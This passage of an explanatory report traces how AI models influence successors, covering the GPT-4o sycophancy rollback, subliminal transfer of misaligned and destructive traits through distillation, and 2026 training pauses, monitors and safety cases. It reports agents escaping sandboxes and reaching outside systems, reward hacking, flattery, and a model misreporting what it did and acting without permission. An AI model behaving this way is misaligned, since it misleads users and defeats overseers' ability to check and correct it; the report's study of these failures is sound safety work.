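OpenAI changed GPT-4o much less often than Cursor changes Composer, but one of its updates still went badly wrong. OpenAI launched GPT-4o in ChatGPT in May 2024, and its *Model Release Notes* list updates in August, September and November 2024 and in January, March and April 2025. Some of the changes reversed earlier ones. For example, the model used more emoji after the January update and fewer after the March update. In the August 2024 entry, OpenAI said that users tended to prefer the new version but that it couldn't explain exactly how the responses differed.

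The April update made GPT-4o sycophantic. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* uses this term for a model that pursues human approval, for example by exploiting quirks in the people who rate it instead of improving its answers. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), GPT-4o flattered people, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The events took just over a week:

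| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI began giving users the update |
| Friday 25 April | The rollout finished |
| Sunday 27 April | OpenAI concluded that the model wasn't behaving as intended, and changed its system prompt late that night |
| Monday 28 April | OpenAI began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours |
| Tuesday 29 April | OpenAI published its first explanation |
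| Friday 2 May | OpenAI published a longer one |

The Decoder reported in *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) that OpenAI restored the old version for free users first and for paying users later on 29 April. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

The system prompt is a set of written instructions that the model receives before a conversation starts. OpenAI changed GPT-4o's system prompt, which reduced much of the harm within hours without a new checkpoint. But the new prompt didn't remove what training had put into the weights, so OpenAI had to bring back the earlier version.

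### What the tests missed

Before the update's release, OpenAI ran automated tests of mathematics, coding, conversation and personality, and the results generally looked good. In a small A/B test, users seemed to like the new model. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mainly with malicious users and high-stakes subjects such as suicide. None of the tests required for deployment measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's researchers had been discussing the risk for some time.

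Experts inside the company also talked to the model, and some thought it felt slightly off. They were more worried about its tone and style, and nobody specifically reported sycophancy. OpenAI chose the favourable test results over these impressions and launched the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

More A/B testing of the same kind wouldn't necessarily have helped. If people enjoy flattery, a test of whether they like the model will favour a flattering one, and a larger sample will only increase confidence in the wrong result. This complicates Cursor's argument that real users expose reward hacking. A programmer finds out fairly soon if the code doesn't run, but someone who asks for personal advice may never learn that the answer was bad.

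In its early assessment, OpenAI attributed the problem to a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial alone. The update used more recent data, changed how the model drew on its memory of users, and made more use of their feedback, including a new reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believed that these changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

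An invented calculation shows how a small shift in rewards can have a large effect. Suppose a flattering answer scores 1 point lower than an honest one on the main signal but 3 points higher on user feedback. If feedback has a weight of 20 per cent, the flattering answer comes out behind:

0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 3 = −0.2

At 30 per cent it comes out ahead:

0.7 × (−1) + 0.3 × 3 = +0.2

Training discourages flattery when the weight of feedback is below 25 per cent and encourages it above that, so a small adjustment to the weighting can reverse the direction of training. OpenAI hasn't published the actual weights, and real training combines many more signals. But the example shows why testing each change separately might not reveal a problem. If the weight started at 20 per cent, two changes that each added 4 percentage points would be harmless alone, but together they would push it past the threshold.

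### How OpenAI handles updates now

After the rollback, OpenAI said it would treat problems such as deception, unreliability and an unsuitable personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence came from testers' impressions and the A/B results looked good. It began adding sycophancy tests to the deployment process and planned an optional trial phase for some updates. It also promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

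On 6 June 2025, OpenAI announced that it was withdrawing another small update, a version of its o4-mini model, after less than a week. The update was meant to improve the length of responses, but automated monitoring had detected an increase in content flags. As with GPT-4o, monitoring found the problem within days, but only after the release.

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. Its successors have continued to change between numbered releases. OpenAI's *Changelog* for developers lists a model name, "chat-latest", that points to whichever chat model ChatGPT currently uses. OpenAI introduced the name on 28 May 2026 and pointed it to new versions on 24 June, 6 August and 7 October. OpenAI recommends other models for developers' commercial products.

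The August update came with its own system card, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), which compares the new models with several earlier ones. The table shows the share of the models' messages that complied with OpenAI's safety policies in long simulated conversations. OpenAI deliberately made these tests difficult, so failures are much more common than in ordinary use.

| Subject | GPT-5.3 Instant | GPT-5.5 Instant | GPT-5.5, May update | GPT-5.5, June update | GPT-5.6 Sol, August |
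|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 98.4% | 99.6% | 98.1% | 99.1% | 98.1% |
| Emotional reliance | 98.7% | 96.5% | 98.8% | 98.9% | 96.1% |
| Self-harm | 81.6% | 83.9% | 85.2% | 96.7% | 90.1% |

The failure rate on self-harm rose from 3.3 to 9.9 per cent between June and August, which OpenAI describes as a statistically significant decline in performance. Comparing the August model only with the fixed reference from the drift example would have missed this, because it still did better than the original GPT-5.5 Instant. A developer needs to compare each new version with the previous one to catch a sudden loss of recent progress, and with an old one to catch slow decline.

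OpenAI released the August model anyway, because trials with real users hadn't shown more undesirable responses. It said it would keep monitoring and investigate why the two kinds of test gave different results. As in April 2025, favourable results from users outweighed a warning from elsewhere. This time, however, OpenAI had measured the problem, compared it with several earlier versions and published the result. The system card has no section on sycophancy, although the announcement, OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026), says that the model corrects users when agreeing wouldn't help them.

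Smaller updates still come with much less information. On 16 March 2026, for instance, the release notes described an update to GPT-5.3 Instant in one sentence about its tone and its teaser-like phrases, and did not mention limitations.

OpenAI warns that scores from an old system card may not be comparable with new ones, because its tests, data and graders change. A developer who wants to measure drift has to keep the old version and run it through the current tests.

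### One name for several models

Each company used one product name for a series of models that behaved differently. A name can also refer to several models at once. Since 6 August 2026, "GPT-5.6 Sol" has meant one version in ChatGPT's ordinary conversations and another in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. OpenAI distinguishes them by adding "August" and "July". Cursor is considering versions of Composer for particular organisations or types of work, so one name could cover many models with different training histories.

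Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* confirms that Composer 2 and Composer 2.5 have the same base, Moonshot's open model Kimi K2.5. Olmo 3 and 3.1 Think 32B also share a base despite their different names.

A model's behaviour can change without new weights. On 10 January 2026, OpenAI accidentally reduced how long GPT-5.2 Thinking would reason on its Extended setting, and restored the old level on 4 February. In September it fixed a fault in how GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna received images, and advised developers in the Changelog to rerun their own tests. For anyone using these models as overseers, the quality of oversight could have changed each time.

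The table compares the two main cases.

| | Composer, March 2026 | GPT-4o, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| How often users got a new version | Up to every five hours | Every few months at most times |
| Check before full deployment | Automated tests | Automated tests, expert testers and a small A/B test |
| How the company found the fault | Monitoring of editing rates | User feedback and internal monitoring |
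| Repair | Change the reward and continue training | Change the system prompt, then restore the old version |
| Newer model known to have replaced the overseer | No | No |

Composer's A/B test showed differences of a few per cent in how users responded, while one GPT-4o update made such a difference that OpenAI withdrew it. Frequent updates can also make a fault harder to undo. OpenAI took about three days from the start of its rollout to conclude that something was wrong. With a five-hour cycle, a developer could deploy 14 more checkpoints in that time, each descended from the faulty version. The developer would then have to restore a checkpoint from before the fault appeared, not just the previous one.

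### Whether anything was handed over

In both cases, the final judgement came from people and from tests that didn't depend on the newest model. Composer's users reacted to its work, and Cursor used benchmarks to decide whether to release a checkpoint. ChatGPT's users and OpenAI's staff judged GPT-4o. If we count generations by changes of overseer, a month with 144 new Composer checkpoints could contain no new generation.

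Every Composer deployment does change which checkpoint helps produce the training data, because each checkpoint takes part in the conversations that train the next one. AlphaZero also replaced the network that produced its training games at regular intervals. People judge a checkpoint's behaviour, much as the rules of Go determine who won, but the checkpoint influences which behaviour they see. One that avoids difficult edits will produce few examples of them to learn from.

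There may also have been handoffs that outsiders can't see. Cursor processes billions of tokens per cycle, so it probably uses a model to judge whether a follow-up message expresses dissatisfaction, but it doesn't identify that model. OpenAI trains its chat models partly on ideal answers written by "humans or existing models", and doesn't specify which models. If either company replaced one of these models with a newer one, that would be a handoff in that role, even if nothing changed for users.

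Composer 2.5 comes closer to overseeing itself. When it makes a mistake during training, Cursor can insert a short hint at that point, such as a list of the tools that are actually available. The model with the hint then acts as teacher, and the same model without the hint learns to give similar answers, so the teacher's only advantage is the hint. For the simulated tasks, Cursor also used "agentic monitoring tools" to find reward hacks, including one where Composer recovered a deleted function's details from a leftover file. Replacing the model behind those tools with Composer would be a much clearer handoff, since Composer would then be checking its own training.

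A routine update would count as a generation if the updated model started grading or monitoring its successor, or writing training data for it. This could happen without anyone deciding that it should. If a company used "chat-latest" to grade another model's answers, its grader would have changed on 24 June, 6 August and 7 October 2026, dates OpenAI chose to suit chat users. The company might not have tested the new grader at any of these three handoffs. With a fixed version, the company could test each replacement before switching.

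The consequences would also be harder to reverse. OpenAI could undo most of the damage to ChatGPT by restoring the old GPT-4o. But if the sycophantic version had graded another model's training during those days, it might have rewarded flattery there too. Restoring the old GPT-4o wouldn't have changed that model's weights. OpenAI would have needed a record of which version graded what to find the affected model and retrain it.

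## Distillation: inheritance between models through training data

A model can influence another by writing its training data as well as by grading its answers. Developers usually have a model write training data as part of distillation, which aims to produce a student model that has much of a large teacher model's ability but is cheaper to run.

Distillation doesn't fit a simple sequence of releases. The developer may never release the teacher, and the student is often smaller and weaker than its teacher despite being newer. A student can also learn from several teachers, which gives it several parent models.

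### How a student learns from a teacher

In the simplest form of distillation, the teacher model generates answers and the student model trains to reproduce them. The answers contain only the tokens the teacher generated, but a developer with full access to the teacher can also give the student the probability of every token the teacher could have generated at each step. For example, the teacher might complete "My favourite animal is the" with "cat" after giving "cat" a probability of 30 per cent and "owl" 50 per cent. With those probabilities, the student can learn that "owl" was more likely.

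The student then trains to reduce the difference between its own probabilities and the teacher's. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, measure this difference at each position in the text as:

difference = Σ p(student) × log [p(student) / p(teacher)]

The distillation loss sums over every token in the vocabulary, and it is zero only when the student and teacher assign the same probability to each one. In on-policy distillation, the student generates the text and the teacher only supplies probabilities for it. A student can therefore learn from a teacher without training on any text the teacher generated.

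### Subliminal learning

In July 2025, Cloud, Le and colleagues reported in *Subliminal Learning* that a teacher can pass on a trait through data that have nothing to do with it. Their main experiments used OpenAI's service for fine-tuning GPT models, which is no longer available for those models. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the design with models that anyone can download:

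1. They instruct a model to love pandas, for example. This is the teacher.
2. The teacher continues 30,000 lists of random-looking numbers.
3. A filter discards everything except correctly formatted numbers, and the researchers keep 10,000 lists.
4. A fresh copy of the original model, without the instruction about pandas, trains on these lists. This is the student.
5. The researchers ask the student to name its favourite animal.

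A second student trains the same way on lists from a model that never received the instruction. This control shows whether training on numbers would have changed the answers anyway.

One of the largest changes came when the Qwen teacher's instructions favoured Donald Trump. Its student named him in about 78 per cent of answers about politicians, compared with 0.06 per cent for the control. The lists showed little sign of this kind of influence, and a simple classifier trained to tell a biased teacher's lists from ordinary ones scored 0.53, where guessing would score 0.5.

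The effect was far from universal, though. Students of Qwen teachers with a preference for elephants, dogs or tigers named those animals less often than the control did. The effect was weaker in Gemma, and Ministral hardly changed.

*Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) also used number lists to pass on misaligned behaviour. The table shows how often models gave the relevant answer before and after training on the teacher's numbers.

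| Teacher's trait | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers owls | 1.1% | 30.7% | 1.0% | 17.8% |
| Prefers cats | 1.7% | 6.5% | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Prefers dogs | 10.3% | 28.9% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Prefers tigers | 7.9% | 16.1% | 0.4% | 0.8% |
| Prefers whales | 0.6% | 48.1% | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| Gives misaligned answers | 0% | 29.5% | 0% | 0.6% |

The averages hide large differences between runs. For Qwen and whales, the standard deviation was almost 30 percentage points.

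Part of the signal can lie in how often each number appears. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones drawn at the same frequencies, which removed any pattern in their order. This kept 40 to 92 per cent of the effect in the small Pythia models but only 5 to 36 per cent in OLMo models. Cloud and colleagues had found that shuffling the numbers removed most of the effect in GPT-4.1 nano, so the order seems to matter more in some models than in others.

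### Why the starting weights matter

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem about teacher and student models that start from the same weights. *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment* (Chauhan and Shah, 2026) summarises it as showing that one sufficiently small training step on the teacher's outputs, whatever their subject, moves the student's weights towards the teacher's on average.

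A simplified version of the argument is short. Let Δ be the small change in weights that gave the teacher its trait, and let J be a matrix showing how much each output changes when each weight changes. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ. If training reduces the squared difference between their outputs, one step of size η changes the student's weights by:

student's change = η JᵀJΔ

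Multiplying this by the teacher's change shows whether the two point the same way:

Δ · (η JᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

A small step never moves the student away from the teacher, because a square can't be negative. The weights that produce numbers also affect answers about animals, so when the student adjusts its weights to copy the teacher's numbers, it also copies part of the change that made the teacher's answers favor owls. If the two models had started from different weights, most of the difference between their outputs would have come from that, and the guarantee about small steps would not hold.

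The theorem covers only one small training step, while real training takes many. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, therefore studied small image networks over a whole training run. Each network had ten outputs for the digits 0 to 9 and three extra outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher was trained to recognise handwritten digits. The student was trained only on random noise, to copy the teacher's three extra outputs, yet it recognised 55 per cent of real digits, compared with 10 per cent by chance.

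The student's updates pointed slightly towards better digit recognition in 78 per cent of steps. Their average alignment was only 0.0075, where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means the same direction. This weak but consistent push was enough to pass on the skill. When Kitkana and Arora removed it from the updates, the student copied the meaningless outputs as well as before, but its accuracy at recognising digits fell to 10 per cent.

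### Close and distant relatives

Subliminal learning through number lists is much stronger between language models with the same base. Liu and colleagues tried every pairing of Qwen, Llama and Gemma as teacher and student. A Qwen student of a misaligned Qwen teacher gave misaligned answers 45.2 per cent of the time. In all six pairings across families, the rate was below 1 per cent, even though each student trained on the quarter of the lists in which it detected the strongest signal. The pairings with Llama students are weak evidence, because those students gave hardly any misaligned answers even with a Llama teacher.

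In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) propose that an instruction to love cats shifts a model's internal activity in a particular direction, and that the student learns a similar shift from the numbers the teacher generates. In their account, unrelated models represent the same idea differently, so one model's shift means little in another.

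They also compared the Instruct and Think versions of Olmo 3 7B, which have different purposes but are closely related because they share a base. Adding the shift from either model helped that model predict the other's trait-influenced text and numbers. The Olmo shifts made predictions of Qwen's numbers worse.

However, models can share starting weights to different degrees, because two models can share the random weights that exist before pre-training without sharing a finished base model. Tang and colleagues separated these cases by training students on number lists and comparing them with controls. The table's second column shows how many students favoured the target animal more than every control did, and the third shows how much those students' preference typically rose.

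| What teacher and student shared | Students above every control | Median rise (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia base model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same random weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different random weights, data in the same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different random weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
| One Pythia and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 |

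Transfer was statistically detectable in every case, so a shared starting point isn't strictly necessary, although earlier results had suggested it was. But sharing a base model affected transfer far more than sharing random weights alone, so the base model is a useful way to judge whether models are related. The strongest results across different Pythia models often came after long training that also damaged the student's general language ability, so they may overstate the risk in ordinary distillation.

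Sharing a base model matters less when the student learns from the teacher's probabilities. Using on-policy distillation, Tang and colleagues found that a preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings. In 13 of them, the unrelated teacher had more influence than a teacher with the student's base. Some of this is easier to explain than learning from numbers, because the probabilities can reveal that the teacher favoured the word "bear" even if it never appears in the text. When the researchers limited training to the teacher's most likely tokens and removed animal names, almost nothing passed from the 160-million-weight Pythia model to the 410-million-weight one.

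Models that share a base can also diverge during training. In Chauhan and Shah's small image network, a larger training step moved the teacher further from its starting weights. At one setting the teacher still recognised 94.8 per cent of digits, but its student did no better than chance. We can't tell from this how much post-training would have the same effect in a language model, but it suggests that after heavy training, a shared base is a weaker guarantee that a student will inherit from its teacher.

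A student with several teachers may inherit less from each. Chauhan and Shah averaged the outputs of teachers with different starting weights, and the student's accuracy fell from 64 per cent with one teacher to 35 per cent with two and 20 per cent with five. They suggest using several teachers as a defence, though they haven't tested whether it works for language models or preserves the skills a developer wants to pass on.

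Even within one training run, some checkpoints make better teachers than others. Tang and colleagues found that a Pythia model's checkpoint from update 85,000 passed a preference to later checkpoints more strongly than to itself. So a weak result for one checkpoint doesn't rule out strong inheritance by another from the same run.

### Unsafe behaviour in data that look safe

In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) passed a tendency to delete things from one model to another. They trained a Llama model on 150 tasks where deletion was the right response, then had it write plans for 400 safe tasks, such as reading files and producing reports. They discarded every plan that contained words related to deletion and trained a student model on the rest.

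The student then faced ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file, where it could delete something or take a reversible action. It chose the destructive action first in 35.5 per cent of cases, compared with 1.2 per cent for the original model. In a simulation where its actions took effect, 33.9 per cent of sessions ended with something permanently destroyed, up from 6.4 per cent. The average rate of destructive first choices also rose with a Llama teacher and a Qwen student.

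These comparisons include changes caused by distillation in general, so Dang and colleagues trained another teacher on the same tasks with reversible actions in place of deletion. The general effect disappeared once the agents could investigate before acting, but the effect of the deletion habit remained.

Neither the word filter nor a language model that audited the data prevented the transfer. However, in three repetitions the filter kept only 64, 245 and 127 of the biased teacher's 400 plans, compared with at least 397 of the plans from control teachers. A developer would miss this difference by looking only at the filtered data, but recording the rejection rate would give them good reason to examine the teacher.

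Rewriting the data doesn't reliably prevent inheritance either. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) found that animal preferences passed between models through faithful paraphrases of unrelated text, even with strict filtering, although the effect was strong for only two of five animals.

In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) gave a teacher model harmful training in a narrow area, such as medical advice, then had a student with the same starting weights learn from it on benign prompts. Misalignment transferred even when the student wrote every answer and the teacher only scored its tokens, and the effect was stronger than when the student copied the teacher's written answers. The teacher mainly determined which kinds of task the misalignment affected, while the data determined how much of it transferred.

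A model that scores a student's every token is both teaching and overseeing it. A single grade for a whole answer contains much less information, and these experiments don't show that it would pass on a trait in the same way.

### A small family tree

An invented family of four models shows how the ways of counting generations differ. Ash is a large model that its developer never releases because it costs too much to run. Ash grades and audits the other three throughout.

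| Model | Base model | Learned from | Release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | First | People's examples | Never |
| Birch | First | Ash | January |
| Cedar | Second, much smaller | Ash | March |
| Dogwood | First | Birch | June |

Counting releases gives three generations and leaves out Ash, the ancestor of all the others. Counting base models gives two. Counting overseers gives only one, because no model replaces Ash as overseer. Release order is also a poor guide to which models are closely related. Birch, Cedar and Dogwood were released in that order, but only Birch and Dogwood share a base.

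If Ash tends to overlook a certain kind of security flaw, Birch could inherit this tendency from data that never mention security, and Dogwood could then inherit it from Birch without training on Ash's outputs. The experiments with one teacher and one student don't measure how much of the tendency would survive the second transfer. If it did survive, Ash might find nothing wrong with Birch's training data or Dogwood's work, because it would share their blind spot.

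The developer could replace Ash as Dogwood's overseer, which would begin a second generation. Birch would be a poor choice because it taught Dogwood and shares its base. Cedar has a different base, which would make it less likely to have inherited the fault if it learned only from Ash's written answers, but would protect it much less if it learned from Ash's probabilities. An older model that never learned from Ash might be a better check on this fault, even if it were less capable.

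To make this choice, the developer needs to know each model's base and which models, released or not, wrote or scored its training data.

### Testing the student itself

There is a good case for ignoring ancestry and testing the student. Once distillation ends, the student's weights are fixed, and anyone with access can test it. If Dogwood reliably finds the security flaws that Ash missed, its descent from Ash is no reason to reject it for that job.

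Ancestry is also a poor predictor of a student model's behaviour. In Dang and colleagues' main experiment, three students with the same kind of teacher made destructive first choices at rates ranging from 8.8 to 59.8 per cent. A developer couldn't have told them apart by ancestry alone, but could have done so by testing them on ambiguous file tasks.

But a test can miss most of an inherited preference if it leaves out the system prompt used in training. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen student on numbers from a teacher with a preference for wolves. The student mentioned wolves in 50.4 per cent of answers when it received the same system prompt as in training, but in only 12.9 per cent when it received none.

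Nief and colleagues doubt that subliminal learning is a dependable way to pass on behaviour. In their experiments, it depended on the settings of LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights, and disappeared when they trained all the weights. Tang and colleagues did get transfer when training all the weights of a small Pythia model, so LoRA isn't essential. Still, this sensitivity to settings makes it hard to predict how often subliminal learning will occur in commercial training.

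A student model may not inherit exactly the trait a tester expects. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) compared 30 traits and found systematic transfer between related ones, so a student might acquire a trait similar to its teacher's. Liu and colleagues reduced a Qwen student's misaligned answers from 29.5 to 6.4 per cent by penalising changes in the direction associated with misalignment, but a developer using this defence has to know which trait to guard against.

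Knowing a model's ancestors can help a tester decide what to test. If Ash had a history of deleting files, the developer could give Birch and Dogwood extra tests involving files, try several system prompts, and include related behaviour such as closing accounts. The developer could then judge each model on its results, using an overseer that hadn't learned from Ash.

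## Approving training runs and reporting by calendar: OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

Testing a student model after distillation works because its weights no longer change. If a model is still learning, a test result can be out of date within days, and a capable model may do harm before its developer has a finished version to test. Company safety policies already allowed for this to some extent. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR's comparison of several such policies, found that they typically called for evaluations during training as well as before and after deployment.

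In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic went further and began pausing training until it met certain conditions. They also committed to assessing risk at regular intervals, regardless of what they had released in the meantime.

### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI interrupted the training of its most advanced models twice in 2026, both times after its agents got past the restrictions on their test or training environments and reached outside systems. OpenAI's 18 August post, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to deploy. OpenAI also stopped research in which frontier models could run code or reach the internet, then decided separately when each kind of work could resume.

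OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold for longer because it first wanted to see how models behaved in smaller runs, check that its safeguards worked and gather more evidence of alignment. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company restarted the run on 28 August, after putting new safety and security requirements in place. It was still holding back some smaller experimental runs then, so it wasn't simply approving runs in order of size.

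In September OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on a later OpenAI post. The models didn't change during that time, but OpenAI also learned less about them. A pause stops new checkpoints from appearing, but it doesn't by itself provide information about existing ones or improve the overseer, so its value depends on what the developer does in the meantime.

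In August OpenAI used part of the time to extend its monitoring, which had concentrated on internal deployment and the largest reinforcement-learning runs. The new system covers all reinforcement learning and evaluation with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. A detector reads the model's internal activity at every token and passes suspicious cases to slower, more thorough automated investigators. The company therefore checks a model's behaviour continuously during a run, while people decide much less often whether the run may go on.

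OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models. This handoff could happen during a training run, without a new model being released at the time.

### What a safety case for a run has to establish

On 28 September, OpenAI proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* to require structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. It hopes that these documents will eventually amount to safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, about the risks of a system. Other safety-critical industries already use safety cases, but OpenAI acknowledges that it would be hard to make one for an AI model as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

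People usually write a safety case for a system they are about to deploy. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines it as an argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. But the idea of a safety case for training dates back to at least 2024, when *Safety cases for frontier AI* asked developers to explain why a system was safe enough to develop as well as to deploy, and counted training and fine-tuning as development.

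A case for a finished model concerns one set of weights in a known use, so the team can test those weights and cite the results. A case for a run concerns every set of weights that the run will produce, and most of them don't exist yet when the team writes it. The team has to argue mainly about the process. 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a detailed account for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, lists three parts:

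- **Alignment training:** The team has to reduce the risk that training teaches the model to misbehave. AI agents look for and repair tasks that a model could cheat on, people review the data, and the team tracks whether the model recognises tests and changes its behaviour.
- **Containment:** The sandbox (a closed-off computing environment) and the systems that host it have to hold. Testers keep attacking them to find weaknesses.
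- **Monitoring:** Monitors have to catch known kinds of misbehaviour, and staff have to respond to priority alerts within a set time.

The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* adds that OpenAI recommends attacking the sandbox with checkpoints from frontier runs. If a checkpoint fails to escape, that is good evidence that the sandbox can contain that checkpoint. But the sandbox also has to contain the last checkpoint of the run, which will probably be the strongest, so the team needs either a safety margin or a new test as the model improves. Bootstrapped oversight has the same difficulty with step size, but with an overseer instead of a sandbox.

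A calculation with invented numbers shows how quickly a case can weaken. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a run produces a model that attempts something seriously harmful, a 5 per cent chance that the attempt gets out of the sandbox, and a 10 per cent chance that the monitors then miss it:

0.10 × 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.0005, or 0.05 per cent

A case that is convincing in the first week of a run may be wrong by the last week, because a more capable checkpoint might be worse on all three counts. If the chances rose to 20, 20 and 30 per cent later in the run, the overall risk would be 1.2 per cent. This is 24 times as high as before, although none of the three chances would have risen more than fourfold.

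The guidelines include some protection against a team believing its own argument too readily. Another member of staff writes a dissent, looking for weaknesses in the case and estimating the risk separately, and the training team has to reply. Senior leaders, including a head or vice president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run.

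In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi supports having many veto points but would ideally also give vetoes to the board and technical staff, so that the power doesn't sit at one level of management. He thinks OpenAI should follow every guideline, but doubts that doing so would amount to a real safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

### When a case has to be reopened

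Under the guidelines, a new problem that might invalidate the case, such as a security hole, starts a plan to pause every affected run. A run also pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time.

In August, OpenAI aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting concerning activity. For the most serious alerts, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that it was a false alarm, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they can't. By November it also had a "control room" that can cut off a research model's further output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, IT之家 reports. Under these targets, a run that triggers one of the most serious alerts could continue for about an hour after detection. At the five to fifteen minutes per step that Fireworks gave for Composer's simulated training, the weights would change four to twelve times in that hour.

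A run can also go beyond what its case covers without triggering an alarm, just by continuing for longer. Ai2 resumed its Olmo 3 run for another 21 days. A rule that applies whenever a run continues ought to cover this, but a team could argue that its existing permission includes the extra weeks. The case could settle this in advance by stating how long the run may last or how capable the model may become.

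The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning and don't cover internal or external deployment. They could also leave out some distillation. If a model in an approved run wrote examples for another model, the guidelines wouldn't cover supervised fine-tuning on those examples, even though the second model might inherit the first one's faults.

Pre-training also falls outside it. Anthropic did delay pre-training new frontier models by six weeks, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report. The company said it decided this independently of any safety incidents.

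### Approving one environment at a time

Anthropic has also paused training in individual reinforcement-learning environments. Each environment consists of tasks, the tools a model may use on them and a way of scoring the results, and a single run can draw on many environments. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), a post of 31 August, Anthropic says that it stopped training its unreleased models in higher-risk environments for several weeks and during that time built a detector for attempts to break out. Most reinforcement learning had resumed by the end of August, but some environments still needed human review and others an improved detector.

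There had been a similar pause before. By spring Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could check them, and had discovered that some runs had accidentally trained on a model's written reasoning. In April it froze all changes to its environments for about a month and rebuilt the system. It found problems in more than 10 per cent of the environments it was using, and each repaired environment had to pass a new review before it could enter another run.

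Checking environments gets closer to the causes of misbehaviour than checking models does. Every model that trains on a flawed environment can learn the same habit from it, so repairing that environment may help several models at once. To test how much damage such environments can do, Anthropic trained a model on 80 real ones that models had cheated on or could have. In simulations, this model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other systems. It also gave advice on making biological weapons when that would satisfy a grader. None of the public models Anthropic ran through the same cybersecurity simulations misbehaved as badly.

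But an unwanted behavior can't always be traced to one faulty environment. In February, during the main reinforcement-learning run for Mythos Preview, Anthropic noticed that the model was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It had learned to do this in environments that did mention one. It was also adding repeated caveats because they earned a reward for honesty. Someone inspecting each environment separately might not have predicted that the notes would spread to other tasks, so the developer also has to monitor the run as a whole.

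Anthropic went back to a checkpoint from before the behaviour appeared, discarding three days of training, and changed the environments. The rollback shows another weakness of counting checkpoints, because the discarded checkpoints were newer than the one Anthropic resumed from, but the final model doesn't descend from them.

Anthropic found that reviewers had sometimes dismissed a monitor's correct warnings about environments as false alarms, which kept flawed environments in training for longer.

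### GPT-6.1 Astra

A completed training run doesn't always lead to a release. In late September OpenAI cancelled the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra. thezvi quotes a Wall Street Journal report in which Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model had got worse in two areas. It was less honest than GPT-6 Astra about what it had and hadn't done, and it continued with tasks without asking permission, sometimes turning to outside tools even when this might be unsafe. OpenAI said that GPT-6.1 Astra wasn't one of the models involved in the September pause.

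Four weeks earlier, OpenAI had called GPT-6 Astra its most aligned model yet. In a simulated hacking test that tempted models to cheat, GPT-5.6 Sol went after forbidden targets in 56 per cent of attempts, while GPT-6 Astra never did. Such results are evidence about the model tested, but as GPT-6.1 Astra shows, they may be weak evidence about the next model, even one with a nearly identical name.

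OpenAI hopes to use the base of GPT-6.1 Astra for more reinforcement-learning runs and for future GPT-6 models. If it does, GPT-6.1 Astra will have successors even though it was never released. A successor trained from the base would be more like a sibling than a child, because it would share GPT-6.1 Astra's pre-training but not its last round of reinforcement learning. If that last round made GPT-6.1 Astra deceptive, the successor would start without that training, but it would still have any problem that began in pre-training.

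If OpenAI used GPT-6.1 Astra to grade or monitor another model before cancelling the release, the cancelled model could still affect later ones.

The cancellation supports checks before release, since internal tests found the problem in time, but such tests don't always do so. Anthropic says its audits before release did not detect the degree of misalignment that this summer's incidents revealed in its models. It has since added tests for such behaviour, including a hacking exercise with no legitimate solution.

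### Reviews when a model gets more access

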